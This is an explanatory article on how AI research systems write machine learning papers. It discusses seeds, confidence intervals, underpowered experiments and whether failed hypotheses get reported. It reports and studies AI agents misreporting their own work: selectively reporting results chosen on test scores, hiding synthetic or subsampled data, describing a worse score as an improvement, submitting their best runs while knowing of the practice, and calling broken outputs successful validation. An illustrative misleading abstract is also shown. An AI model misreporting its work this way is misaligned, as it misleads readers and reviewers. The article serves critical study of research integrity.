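# Reporting of negative results, variance and uncertainty in AI-written machine learning papers

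## How AI systems write machine learning papers, and what an honest report contains

An AI research system is software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry a scientific study from an idea through experiments to a written paper. Many of these systems study machine learning itself because a machine learning experiment is a computer program. The program trains a model on some examples, measures its accuracy on held-back examples (the test set), and compares the score with that of an existing method (the baseline). Software that can write and run code can therefore do the whole study without a laboratory and, in principle, without a person.

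AI-written machine learning papers look much like the ones people submit to conferences, but they may not accurately report what happened in the experiments. Runs crash, scores vary by chance, and a system that tries many versions of an experiment can report only those with the best results.

Many AI systems now write machine learning papers. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) catalogued 139 public code repositories in June 2026, though the count includes benchmarks and software libraries as well as working agents. The history usually starts with the system in *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which modified a small working program that people gave it and wrote papers for less than $15 each. Its successor, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), writes its own starting code and searches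 over many versions of an experiment. One of its papers passed peer review at a workshop. Other systems run continuously to produce papers in bulk, and *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 166 papers from 417 hours of operation. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach, adding only short guidelines to a general coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) chooses its own research question.

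*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) compares systems that start with different amounts of human input, from a topic alone to a ready-made problem with datasets and metrics. A system that is given its metric has one less thing it can change partway through.

### One project, step by step

An invented project can illustrate the stages. An AI system proposes that a text classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative would become more accurate if, halfway through training, it dropped the 10% of training examples with the highest loss. Loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and the theory is that many of the high-loss examples are mislabeled.

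This idea was one of many, and readers will not hear of the ones that were dropped. Lu and colleagues had each language model generate about fifty ideas per topic. Of GPT-4o's 51 ideas on one topic, 41 passed a novelty check, 17 got through the experiments and 16 became papers. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced 38 papers from 51 ideas. The experiment stage removed ideas whose code did not run to completion, not ideas whose hypotheses failed, so this loss is fairly innocent.

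The system then writes a plan. It will train with and without pruning on three datasets, five times each, and will count the hypothesis as supported if pruning raises mean accuracy by at least one percentage point on two of the three. An agent can easily drop or change this success criterion later. Tang and colleagues designed their pipeline to guard against an agent modifying the criteria, adding experiments that nobody requested, or declaring success on incomplete results. Such departures from the plan are hard to detect afterwards because the same agent does the work and reports on it.

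AI systems can also drop planned work. In 24% of their 117 papers, Zhang and colleagues found experiments that departed from the plan or from the manuscript, for example because the code omitted a promised baseline. Sometimes agents also drop the larger question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days each to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours.

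The system then runs the code, which may fail. In the invented project, every run on the third dataset exhausts the memory and crashes. The AI Scientist retries a broken experiment up to four times. Its successor marks the attempt as buggy and may or may not repair it later. A crash is not evidence against the hypothesis, but if the paper leaves it out, a test planned for three datasets will look as if it was planned for two.

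The system also tries dropping 5% and 20% of the examples, finds no improvement, and discards those variants. Discarding variants is a normal part of search, and the successor to The AI Scientist passes only the most promising version from each stage to the next. It becomes a problem when the choice depends on the test set, because the top score among many is partly luck. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined that successor and another system, Agent Laboratory. Both had access to test results when choosing which experiments to report, and both favoured strong test scores even where the training or validation results were weak. Both also occasionally made up a synthetic dataset or used only a subsample of the one they had, without disclosing it in the paper.

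Yamada and colleagues built a system that repeats training runs with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) and computes the mean and standard deviation across them. Information about spread can therefore exist, whether or not the paper reports it.

An AI system can misinterpret its results during analysis, before it starts writing. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) scored the records of agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model or to optimise hardware designs. Of the experiments that the agents read as improvements, only 16% in the training task and 29% in the hardware task beat the best result so far. Later experiments built on 91% and 52% of these supposed improvements, respectively. The agents were trying to improve a score rather than write papers, but a paper based on such readings could be wrong even if it omitted nothing.

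The FARS pipeline goes on to follow-up analysis only if the main experiments support continuing. This saves computing time, and Tang and colleagues do keep negative outcomes as results in their own right. But a failed hypothesis presumably reaches the writing stage with fewer experiments to explain why it failed.

The system writes the manuscript from the records of earlier stages. In The AI Scientist, these are figures and notes in the style of a lab journal, so a failure that the notes omit is unlikely to reach the paper. An automated reviewer, another language model prompted with a conference's reviewing guidelines, then scores the manuscript. Because it sees only the manuscript, it can point out that a baseline is missing but can't detect a crash that went unreported. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied added caveats to their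 existing findings and continued in the same direction.

### The manuscript and the run record

Most of what the hypothetical project's paper left out is still on disk in the run record, which consists of the code, logs, configuration and output files from the experiments. Readers normally get only the manuscript.

Papers by people have the same gap. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, call the loss of failed experiments and rejected hypotheses the "Storytelling Tax". To estimate the cost of failure, they analysed 24,008 agent runs on a set of research-engineering tasks and found that failed runs accounted for 90% of the money spent. Unlike people, AI research systems can keep a record of failures with almost no extra effort, because their instructions, intermediate results and abandoned directions are already text.

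A reviewer can judge a paper from the manuscript alone (text-only review) or check its claims against the outputs in the run record (record-checked review). Luo and colleagues built an automated auditor to detect methodological flaws. Its accuracy was 51%, about chance, when it had only the paper. With the logs and code, accuracy rose to 74%, so the auditor was still wrong about a quarter of the time.

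The record itself may also be incomplete. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark that gave nine agents open scientific problems, required each paper to come with files such as a timestamped plan from before the evaluation runs, training logs for every seed, and a record of attempted work. The required files or records were inadequate in 128 of 135 submissions. Without a dated plan, it is very hard to show that a success criterion was changed.

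### What an honest report states

An honest report of an experiment states whether the hypothesis was supported, not supported or unresolved under the criterion set in the plan. It reports the variation between runs, since the same code gives a different score with a different seed. It also gives the uncertainty of its estimates, usually as a confidence interval, which is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, such as 95%. Finally, it describes the limits of the conclusion, including which models, data and settings it covers and anything that went wrong during the experiment.

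Variation between runs is easy to confuse with uncertainty about their average. Running more seeds reduces the uncertainty but not the variation.

Suppose the pruning project ended like this. On product reviews, the five ordinary runs scored 83.0, 83.5, 84.1, 84.6 and 85.3, an average of 84.1. The five runs with pruning scored 83.4, 83.8, 84.3, 84.9 and 85.6, an average of 84.4. On film reviews the average fell from 78.9 to 78.2. A bad abstract might read:

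> We introduce Loss-Guided Pruning, a simple and general way to make text classifiers more accurate. It improves accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on product reviews and remains competitive on film reviews, and the gains grow with larger models. Our results demonstrate that mislabelled examples hold back modern language models and that practitioners should prune by default.

The 1.5 points come from setting the best pruned run (85.6) against the average ordinary run (84.1). The best ordinary run reached 85.3. Nobody trained a larger model. The same experiments would support this version:

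> We tested whether dropping the 10% of training examples with the highest loss, halfway through training, raises a small text classifier's accuracy by at least one percentage point on two of three datasets. It did not. With five seeds per condition, mean accuracy changed by +0.3 points on product reviews (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 1.6) and by −0.7 points on film reviews (−1.9 to 0.5). The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.9 points on product reviews and 0.8 on film reviews. All runs on the third dataset ran out of memory and crashed. Single runs that dropped 5% or 20% of the examples did no better. We tested only one small model. We cannot rule out a one-point gain on product reviews.

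The honest abstract is longer and duller. It also shows that the two datasets support different conclusions, which the bad one obscures. The interval for film reviews has an upper limit of 0.5, so a one-point gain there looks unlikely. A gain that large is still an open question for product reviews, and someone with more computing time could settle it.

### Four kinds of fault

The bad abstract combines invention, omission, favourable wording and statistical ignorance. These are worth keeping apart, because catching them takes different evidence.

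The sentence about larger models is invented, with no experiment behind it. Lu and colleagues found a small real case in one of their system's papers, which said the runs had used V100 graphics chips when they had used H100s. The system had no way of knowing which chips were used. Outright invention of results may be less common than it looks, though. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written submissions by hand. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A misplaced number misleads the reader just as badly, but it is a sign of confusion in the write-up, not of an experiment that never took place.

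The paper omits the crashed dataset and the two abandoned variants, and readers can't tell this from the text. Omission becomes selective reporting when the choice of what to leave out depends on the results. Readers need the run record to detect it with any confidence.

Favourable wording includes calling a drop of 0.7 points "competitive". Lu and colleagues give a real example, in which a paper written by their system reported a "3.3% improvement (from 0.090 to 0.093)" on a measure where lower is better. The paper printed both numbers, so a careful reader could catch the mistake without opening the logs. It also printed the results of every experiment, which shows that a paper can report every result and still describe a bad one favourably.

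An AI system can misreport results out of statistical ignorance, without any motive to make its method look good. It could print all ten product-review scores and then announce the 0.3-point difference as a real gain. It could also see that the interval includes zero and conclude that pruning has no effect. Both conclusions treat an inconclusive result as settled. Kirgis and colleagues saw something close to the second error. Their agents rejected hypotheses on small, hand-curated or synthetic datasets and presented these underpowered negative results (from tests too small or too narrow to detect an effect of the size that matters) as substantive findings. This is evidence against the idea that AI research systems only oversell their methods.

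*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) classifies faults differently. It lists made-up results separately from conclusions without significance tests or confidence intervals, but it groups exaggeration with the concealment of negative results. Those two often occur together, but a reader can often catch exaggeration in the manuscript itself, while finding concealment usually requires the record of the experiments.

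The 1.5-point figure is harder to classify. Comparing the best run of one method with the average of another might be concealment or ignorance of why the comparison is unfair, and the abstract would look the same either way. The agent's transcript sometimes helps distinguish the two. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise a 2026 case study by Owen, InnovationEval, in which agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and disclosed the selection in passing or not at all. The transcripts showed that the agents were aware of the practice.

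## Seeds, error bars and confidence intervals

In the pruning example, the five ordinary runs on product reviews scored between 83.0 and 85.3, although they all used the same method. To judge whether a one-point gain is real, a reader needs to know how large such chance differences are, where they come from, and how much averaging over several runs reduces them.

### What a new seed changes

Two runs with the same seed draw the same random numbers and should give the same score, apart from small differences that parallel hardware sometimes introduces. A new seed changes only the program's random draws, but a machine learning score also depends on other things that could have turned out differently.

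| Source of variation | What differs | Does a new seed show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | The model's starting weights | Yes |
| Data order | The order of the examples during training | Yes |
| Data split | Which examples go into training and which into the test set | Only if the program draws a new split for each seed |
| Hyperparameter choice | Settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate | Only if the tuning runs again for each seed |
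| Test-set sampling | Which examples the people who built the test set happened to collect | No |
| Sampling from a language model | The words a model picks when it generates an answer | Only if the program controls the sampling, which some commercial services do not allow |

In practice "three seeds" often means that initialisation and data order varied while everything else stayed fixed.

Test-set sampling error is easy to overlook because it causes no spread between runs on the same test set. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, its score on $n$ randomly chosen examples will typically differ from $p$ by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an accuracy of 84% and 1,000 examples, that is 1.2 percentage points. Running more seeds on the same 1,000 examples does not reduce this error. Comparing two methods on the same examples cancels part of it, since an unusually hard test set lowers both scores.

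Changing the seed can also have no effect. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write about three thousand small programs for classifying data in tables, and ran each program with three seeds. Depending on the group of experiments, 69% to 83% of the programs that completed all their runs had exactly the same accuracy each time. A paper based on one of these programs could truthfully report zero variation over three seeds, but readers would learn very little from that about how well the underlying idea works, because other programs for the same idea often scored differently.

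### From three scores to an interval

Suppose three runs of a new method score 83, 84 and 85, and three runs of a baseline score 82, 83 and 84. The standard deviation measures how far individual runs typically fall from their mean:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}{n-1}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of run $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the mean and $n$ is the number of runs. The new method's mean is 84, and its runs deviate from it by −1, 0 and 1. The squares add up to 2, and dividing by $n-1 = 2$ gives 1, so the standard deviation is 1 point. The baseline has the same standard deviation around a mean of 83. With a single run, $n-1$ is zero and the standard deviation is undefined.

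The standard error measures how far the mean of $n$ runs typically falls from the mean of an endless series of runs. It is $s/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 points for each method here. For the difference between two means, the standard errors combine:

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}} \approx 0.82$$

The 95% confidence interval is then

$$(\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2) \pm t^{*} \times SE_{\text{diff}}$$

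The multiplier $t^{*}$ comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from a few runs. It depends on the degrees of freedom, here the total number of runs minus two. For six runs it is 2.78, so the interval is 1 ± 2.27, or about −1.3 to 3.3.

The six runs are compatible with the new method being anywhere from a point worse than the baseline to three points better, but a reader who saw only the means, 84 in bold against 83, would probably conclude that it is better by a point. With ten seeds per method and the same means and spread, the multiplier would fall to 2.10 and the standard error to 0.45. The interval would then be about 0.1 to 1.9, which excludes zero, although the gain could still be too small to matter.

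Suppose two methods are equally good, each with a true standard deviation of 1 point. The last column of this table shows how often their means would still differ by a point or more, in either direction.

| Seeds per method | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for an observed gain of 1 point | Chance of a gap of 1 point or more between equal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 (if the spread is known) | Cannot be computed from the runs | 48% |
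| 3 | 0.82 | −1.3 to 3.3 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.63 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 3% |

These calculations treat the runs as independent. Researchers sometimes run both methods on the same seeds and analyse the difference for each seed. This helps when the seed fixes something that affects both methods, such as the data split, but it can also mislead. If the six runs above were pairs in the order listed, every difference would be exactly 1 and the formula would give an interval of zero width, even though three pairs are too few to justify that certainty.

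Error bars are ambiguous unless the paper defines them. From the same three runs, the new method's result could appear as 84 ± 1.0 (standard deviation), 84 ± 0.6 (standard error) or 84 ± 2.5 (95% confidence interval). The machine learning conference NeurIPS therefore asks authors to state which of these they used and which sources of variation the bars cover, in a checklist that *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) reproduces. The checklist also allows bars of two standard errors, which many readers treat as a 95% interval. With three runs, such bars would contain the true mean only about 82% of the time.

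AI research systems have treated differences between results as real without measuring their uncertainty. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) describes a paper in which an early version of The AI Scientist claimed to have developed an energy-efficient algorithm. Its evidence included a lower prediction error and a fall in training time from 116 to 115 seconds, while memory use went up. The one-second difference is less than 1% of the training time, and the same program's running time can easily vary by that much between runs.

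*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) presents a research agent for aerospace control problems. Its software runs the baseline with several seeds and computes the standard deviation, then re-runs the most promising new configurations on seeds that the search never used. A configuration passes only if its mean beats the baseline's by at least two standard deviations and every run meets the safety constraints.

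The one-point gain in the example would fail this test even with ten seeds, because the threshold is two standard deviations, and more seeds reduce the standard error but not the standard deviation. The rule therefore discards some small but real improvements. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for an agent that picks the best of many configurations. The rule also needs a decent estimate of the standard deviation, which three seeds don't provide. If three runs have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 0.5 to 6.3.

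### Underpowered experiments in ResearchArena

The closest thing to a measurement of these problems in AI-written papers comes from ResearchArena, the setup that Zhang and colleagues used in May 2026 to produce their 117 papers. They tested three coding agents with models from early 2026: Claude Code on Opus 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.4, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code on K2.5. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields of computer science. Five fields, such as compiler optimisation, needed only ordinary processors (CPUs), while the other eight, such as computer vision, needed a graphics processor (GPU). The agents carried out each whole study themselves and revised their work along the way.

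Zhang and colleagues then assessed every paper in three ways. For text-only review, they used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that scores manuscripts on the ICLR conference's 0–10 scale. For record-checked review, all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to the code, logs and results, which produced 351 reviews. Finally, two of the researchers together inspected each paper, its files and the earlier reviews.

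The average score fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code when the reviewers could see the run record. Some of that fall may come from the change of reviewer, since some agents scored much more harshly than others. Codex gave the 117 papers an average of 2.9, while Kimi Code gave them 5.7. But experimental rigour was the weakest of the nine scored qualities for every agent, and the human inspectors also identified it as the main problem.

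In that inspection, Zhang and colleagues flagged 58 of the 117 papers, or 49.6%, as underpowered.

| Agent | Underpowered, all papers | CPU fields | GPU fields | Experiments planned per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 25.6% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 10.6 |
| Codex | 41.0% | 40.0% | 41.7% | 5.7 |
| Kimi Code | 82.1% | 66.7% | 91.7% | 13.2 |
| All | 49.6% | 40.0% | 55.6% | 9.8 |

A paper could be flagged as underpowered for using one random seed where results vary by chance, one small dataset where readers would expect several, or one model size where they would expect a range. It could also be flagged for describing itself as a pilot or feasibility study with limited evidence. The flagged share is therefore not the share of papers without error bars. A paper with ten seeds and correct error bars would be flagged if it used one small dataset, while a paper that ran five seeds on four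 datasets and reported only the means might not be. Zhang and colleagues do not break the flag down by cause.

The pilot criterion matters most for Codex, which often stated the limits of its work in the title. One paper, about how accepted Python answers on the programming site Stack Overflow hold up as software libraries change, has "12-Item Executable Pilot" in its title, so readers can see at once that the sample is very small. Another Codex paper, on adapting an image model to corrupted pictures, used a single frozen model and the CIFAR-10 images in all its experiments. Extra seeds would have helped little there, because the study's main weakness was its narrow scope.

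The percentages are uncertain because there are only 39 papers per agent. If those papers were independent, the 95% intervals would be roughly 15% to 41% for Claude Code, 27% to 57% for Codex and 67% to 91% for Kimi Code. Kimi Code clearly did worse than the other two, but the difference between Claude Code and Codex could be due to chance.

Kimi Code planned the most experiments but spent the least time overall, averaging 4.1 hours per paper, compared with 6.8 for Codex and 13.0 for Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Kimi Code planned more than it could carry out, and that Codex produced limited evidence because its plans were small. The numbers are consistent with this, but three agents are too few to establish a pattern.

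The agents' instructions may also have influenced how many seeds they used. The planning guidelines called for "a fixed random seed", the same one for the new method and every baseline, and listed using fewer seeds as the first cut if a plan went over budget. But the writing guidelines called for the number and values of the seeds and included a sample table with error bars, and reviewers were supposed to check whether results came from several seeds. A fixed seed makes a run exactly repeatable, but it can't show whether the result would hold up with a different seed. An agent could therefore have lost marks in review for following the planning guidelines. Not every agent stopped at one seed, though. Judging by their titles, two of Claude Code's papers were about agreement between seeds.

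Zhang and colleagues also tested whether faster hardware would help by having Codex repeat the eight GPU fields on H100 chips instead of the older A6000. Its average record-checked score fell from 4.50 to 4.26. Scores rose in three fields, stayed level in one and fell in four, with the largest fall (1.00) in datasets and benchmarks. Applying the t-based formula to the eight differences they list gives a mean change of −0.20 and an interval from −0.56 to 0.17. The faster hardware therefore brought no visible improvement, and a large one looks unlikely, but the data do not show that it made the papers worse. Because the outcome was a review score, the test does not show whether Codex ran more seeds on the H100s.

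### Nobody seems to have counted the error bars

No one appears to have published a count of how many AI-written machine learning papers use several seeds, show error bars or run a significance test, though several studies report something close to one.

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) had six AI research systems produce 45 manuscripts from specifications based on award-winning conference papers. Ten passed an automated review, and three human experts then reviewed each one. The experts' instructions included assessing whether error bars, confidence intervals and significance tests were present and adequate, but their ratings covered six broader qualities, such as technical quality and clarity. A low mark for technical quality could therefore mean missing error bars or many other things.

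Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems and found that 83% came with public code but only 38% with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. These are percentages of systems, not papers, and whether developers release a system's traces doesn't determine whether its papers report the spread carefully. But when a paper omits the spread, outsiders often can't work it out themselves because the seeds or traces aren't available.

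The material for a proper count already exists. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required an AI system as the main author, received 253 complete submissions, about 64% of them on AI and machine learning. Each came with a checklist adapted from the NeurIPS one. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the papers, reviews and checklists are public, but gives no tally of the answers on statistics. Someone could compare each answer with the paper in a few days. People co-wrote many of the submissions, so the result would not describe fully automated systems.

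ResearchArena's 117 papers are public too, along with their code and logs, so a reader could count how many ran only one seed and how many ran several but left out the spread. The second group could be fixed by adding a column to a table, without the extra computing that the first group would need.

### Running the whole study again

A confidence interval over seeds reflects only the variation between runs of the same program. If the same AI research system repeated the study, it might write a different program, analyse the data differently or choose another hypothesis. A single paper normally contains one program and one analysis, so using more seeds can't show how much the results would vary across repeated studies.

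The word "seed" means different things in different papers. *ScientistOne* (2026) compares 75 papers from five systems, each run on five tasks with three seeds per task, where a seed is a fresh run of the entire research system. In ResearchArena, a seed is one of the 13 fields.

Ning and colleagues measured how much scores vary when agents repeatedly implement the same written idea from scratch. They scored all the programs on the same test examples. In a typical case, twelve programs for one idea scored between 86.25% and 87.50% on 160 examples, a difference of two examples. In their main follow-up experiment, the standard deviation between programs for the same idea was 1.17 points (95% interval 0.46 to 1.70) for agents with a tight limit on calls to the language model, and 0.98 (0.58 to 1.40) for agents that worked more freely. A one-point gain reported from a single program is therefore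 about the size of this standard deviation.

Ning and colleagues express the combined uncertainty as a variance. If a study uses $J$ programs with $K$ seeds each, the variance of its estimate of the idea's average score is

$$v = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{JK}$$

where $\sigma_M$ is the standard deviation between programs and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation between seeds. Suppose that $\sigma_M$ is 1 point and $\sigma_R$ is 0.45, which is roughly the ratio in their data. One program with one seed gives a standard error of 1.10 points. Running nine more seeds of that program lowers it only to 1.01. Ten programs with one seed each bring it down to 0.35, because every new program comes with a new seed anyway.

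Computing time is therefore best used for more seeds and more test data when someone plans to reuse the program itself, and for other implementations when a paper recommends the idea behind it. In one comparison by Ning and colleagues, the programs that scored best during development beat the baseline by an average of 0.80 points on new data, while new programs written for the same ideas beat it by 0.35. A few tasks accounted for most of that gap, which was only about 0.02 points on the median task.

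These programs were small and mostly insensitive to seeds, so the ratio will not hold for all of machine learning. Even within the study, seeds mattered more than implementation for ideas about when to stop training. In deep reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, results are known to be highly sensitive to the seed.

AI systems also differ in how they analyse data, although the evidence for this comes from outside machine learning. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same stock-trading data and the same six hypotheses. For each hypothesis, it compared the interquartile range of the agents' estimates (the width of the middle half) with the standard error that a typical agent reported. The range was between 0.6 and 15 times the standard error, and more than three times for four of the six hypotheses. In one case, a choice between absolute and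 signed values in a calculation moved the median estimate from a rise of 1.6% a year to a fall of 0.6%. An agent's own error bar would not reflect this difference. Economists call such disagreement between analysts a "nonstandard error".

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that agents in other fields also reached sharply different conclusions from identical data. Careless work explains little of this disagreement. According to the summary in *ForkSCOPE* (2026), 86% of those agents' reports passed an independent AI check of their methods, and the spread of conclusions was comparable to that in studies of human analysts. Removing the reports that failed the check reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

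When a system also picks the question, its results can vary even more. Claude Code's three attempts at causal learning in ResearchArena led to three papers on different problems, with record-checked scores of 5.33, 3.33 and 4.67. This spread combines differences in ideas, execution and reviewing, so it is weak evidence of how reliable any particular finding is. Testing a finding's reliability would require giving the system the same hypothesis several times.

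Researchers who evaluate AI agents often skip repeat runs because of the cost. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) used one long run per agent and task and reported no error bars for its main results, though an appendix gives means and standard deviations over four runs on six benchmarks. *ML-AutoResearch* also has no error bars, because repeating full training runs would have exceeded the budget. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) acknowledges that, with one run per paper, it is unknown how much the results would change if other agents repeated the work. Cost is a weaker excuse for small studies. The ResearchArena papers cost about $9 each, so having an agent redo one ten times from the same hypothesis would cost around $90.

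## Whether AI-written papers report failed hypotheses

Even when a study runs many seeds and clearly shows that its hypothesis failed, the resulting paper can read like a success. Measuring how often AI research systems write such papers requires first defining a reported negative result, because several common outcomes are easy to mistake for one.

### What counts as a reported negative result

A paper reports a negative result if it meets four conditions. It states the main hypothesis and the success criterion that the system set before seeing the results. The experiment ran as intended and could have supported the hypothesis. The result fell short of the criterion. The abstract or conclusion states this clearly, so readers don't have to infer it from a table.

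The honest abstract for the pruning project counts as reporting a failed hypothesis. It leaves open whether pruning helps on product reviews, but it reports that the hypothesis did not meet the criterion in the plan.

Suppose instead that pruning had left accuracy unchanged and cut training time by 8%. The hypothesis was about accuracy, so the result is still negative, and the paper can add the time saving as a side finding. If the abstract leads with the time saving and accuracy appears only in a table, the paper has published the numbers without reporting the negative result. Side findings like this can also arise by chance. If two methods are equally good on ten independent secondary metrics, tests at the usual two-sided 5% threshold will show a "significant" advantage for the new one on at least one metric about 22% of the time.

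Real cases can be harder to classify. One paper by FARS, the system that produces papers in bulk, tests a change to a method for compressing language models. It reports a modest gain in accuracy but higher perplexity, meaning the compressed model got worse at predicting text. Whether this is a negative result depends on which metric the original proposal treated as the main one.

An AI system can also rewrite the hypothesis. After the pruning experiment fails, it might write that it had expected pruning to make little difference to small classifiers and that the experiment confirmed this. Social scientists call this HARKing, for "hypothesising after the results are known". It is fine to form a new hypothesis from a failed experiment, but the same data can't also test it, and the paper should still report the original failure. Readers need a dated plan to detect the rewriting, as they do to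 detect a changed success criterion.

If an AI system writes no paper about a failed project, the negative result goes unreported, even if the system's other papers are honest. Researchers call this the file drawer problem. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) extends the concern to AI research systems, whose language models learn from a literature that already lacks many failed experiments. Unreported failures can also include ideas that would work under different conditions. *The Life of a Negative Result* (2026), a blog post, describes a set of long runs in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. After the rest of the training recipe had changed, one agent, running on Claude Opus 5, retried a setting that had not helped earlier and beat its own record.

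Crashes and bugs can make a failed idea look successful or a good idea look bad. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), models described broken outputs as "successful hypothesis validation". These outputs included placeholder reward signals and a mean absolute error of exactly zero, which on real data nearly always means a bug. In the training runs from the blog post, an agent running on Grok 4.5 twice discarded a sound modification because of a scaling error in its own code. If that agent had written a paper, it could have reported in good faith a negative result that its experiment never established. Even honestly reported failures therefore need to be checked against the code as much as claimed successes do.

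### The paper that passed review at an ICLR workshop

The best-known negative result by an AI research system is in a paper that passed peer review in 2025 at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. According to ICLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* page, the workshop series (ICBINB) exists to build a community that discusses surprising and negative results. The theme that year was challenges in applied deep learning. Under ICBINB's *Reviewer Guidelines*, reviewers had to identify each paper's negative outcome and assess how well the paper investigated it. Reviewers could nominate papers for an award for the most surprising negative result.

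Yamada and colleagues prompted their system with the workshop's broad theme, including the idea that earlier attempts to improve deep learning had not always worked. They then picked its most promising outputs at each stage. They chose three manuscripts to submit based on whether the idea fitted the workshop, the code implemented it correctly and ran without errors, and the formatting was right. They did not edit the papers.

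The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. Reviewers knew that three were AI-generated but not which ones. One of the three, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold and put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said that they would very likely have accepted it, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance to do with any AI-generated paper. The other two did not reach the threshold.

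The workshop invited negative results, and the successful paper reported one. The test shows that in 2025 an AI research system could write an account of a failed idea that human reviewers found good enough for a workshop, but it is weaker evidence of how good the system's papers usually were. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of the three papers had independently had a 70% chance of passing, at least one would have passed 97% of the time, and no more than one about 22% of the time. One success out of three is therefore consistent with the system's papers being typical for the workshop or a good deal worse. The researchers' own review found that one of the three met the standard for a workshop and none met that for the main conference.

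Yamada and colleagues point out that without their manual selection the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others, at greater cost. That is a good answer to doubts about whether the system wrote the successful paper, but we still don't know how many of the unselected papers would have passed. Kirgis and colleagues observe that blind review lets developers announce acceptances without ever disclosing failed attempts. Yamada and colleagues did disclose all three submissions and sent the papers nowhere else.

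The test is even weaker evidence of whether the system would report a failure when nobody had asked for one. The prompt, the choice of papers and the reviewers' instructions all favoured negative results. An earlier version of The AI Scientist, which was not asked for negative results, described a worse score as a 3.3% improvement. A fairer test would give a system the same ideas and experimental results twice, once for a workshop on failures and once for an ordinary conference, and compare the two abstracts.

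Acceptance also doesn't establish that the negative result was correct. The reviewers worked from the manuscript, and the guidelines did not require them to read the appendix. Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementation of the main idea among their system's common faults, and that alone can make a method fail. If the code is right, though, the idea had a generous test, because the system carries the best-performing version forward at each stage.

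### FARS and its rule for failed tests

FARS has a written rule that allows papers on failed hypotheses, even when no workshop has asked for them. It produced its 166 papers in a continuous public run that cost about $186,000. In the June 2026 report on the system, Tang and colleagues describe each paper as a hypothesis and an attempt to test it. A failed test can become a negative-result paper if the experiment clearly tests the hypothesis and the limitations are explicit. The rule doesn't require such a paper, and it doesn't cover experiments that fail without clearly testing the hypothesis, for instance because a baseline never ran properly.

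The pipeline fixed the hypothesis early. An ideation agent started from nine suggested topics, read the literature and wrote proposals, each with a single hypothesis, an experimental design and success criteria. A second agent argued against weak ideas, and a third accepted each proposal, rejected it or sent it back for revision. After repeated rejections, the system took the best available draft to avoid endless revision.

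A planning agent then turned the proposal into a list of tasks that software could check and run in order: setting up the environment, running the baselines, running the main experiments, evaluating effectiveness and running further analysis. The effectiveness evaluation keeps failed hypotheses from reaching the analysis stage.

Reviewers at a venue like ICBINB had to judge how well a paper investigated its negative outcome, so skipping that analysis could count against it. A FARS paper could report a failed idea honestly and still leave readers unsure whether the idea was wrong or the implementation was poor.

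At the writing stage, one agent works out which claims the evidence supports before another drafts the text. This should make it harder for the drafting agent to add a flattering claim. Later checks compare the numbers with the output files and look for overstated conclusions.

Tang and colleagues put all 166 papers on a public page, including the weak ones, and published the proposals, plans, code and logs. After a human integrity check, they also submitted three papers to a preprint archive, one of which reports a negative result.

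Volunteer reviewers with access to the run records wrote 282 usable reviews of 140 papers. The other 26 papers received no review. Tang and colleagues also ran the papers through the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer that ResearchArena also used.

| | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Papers scored | 140 | 165 |
| Access to the run record | Yes | No |
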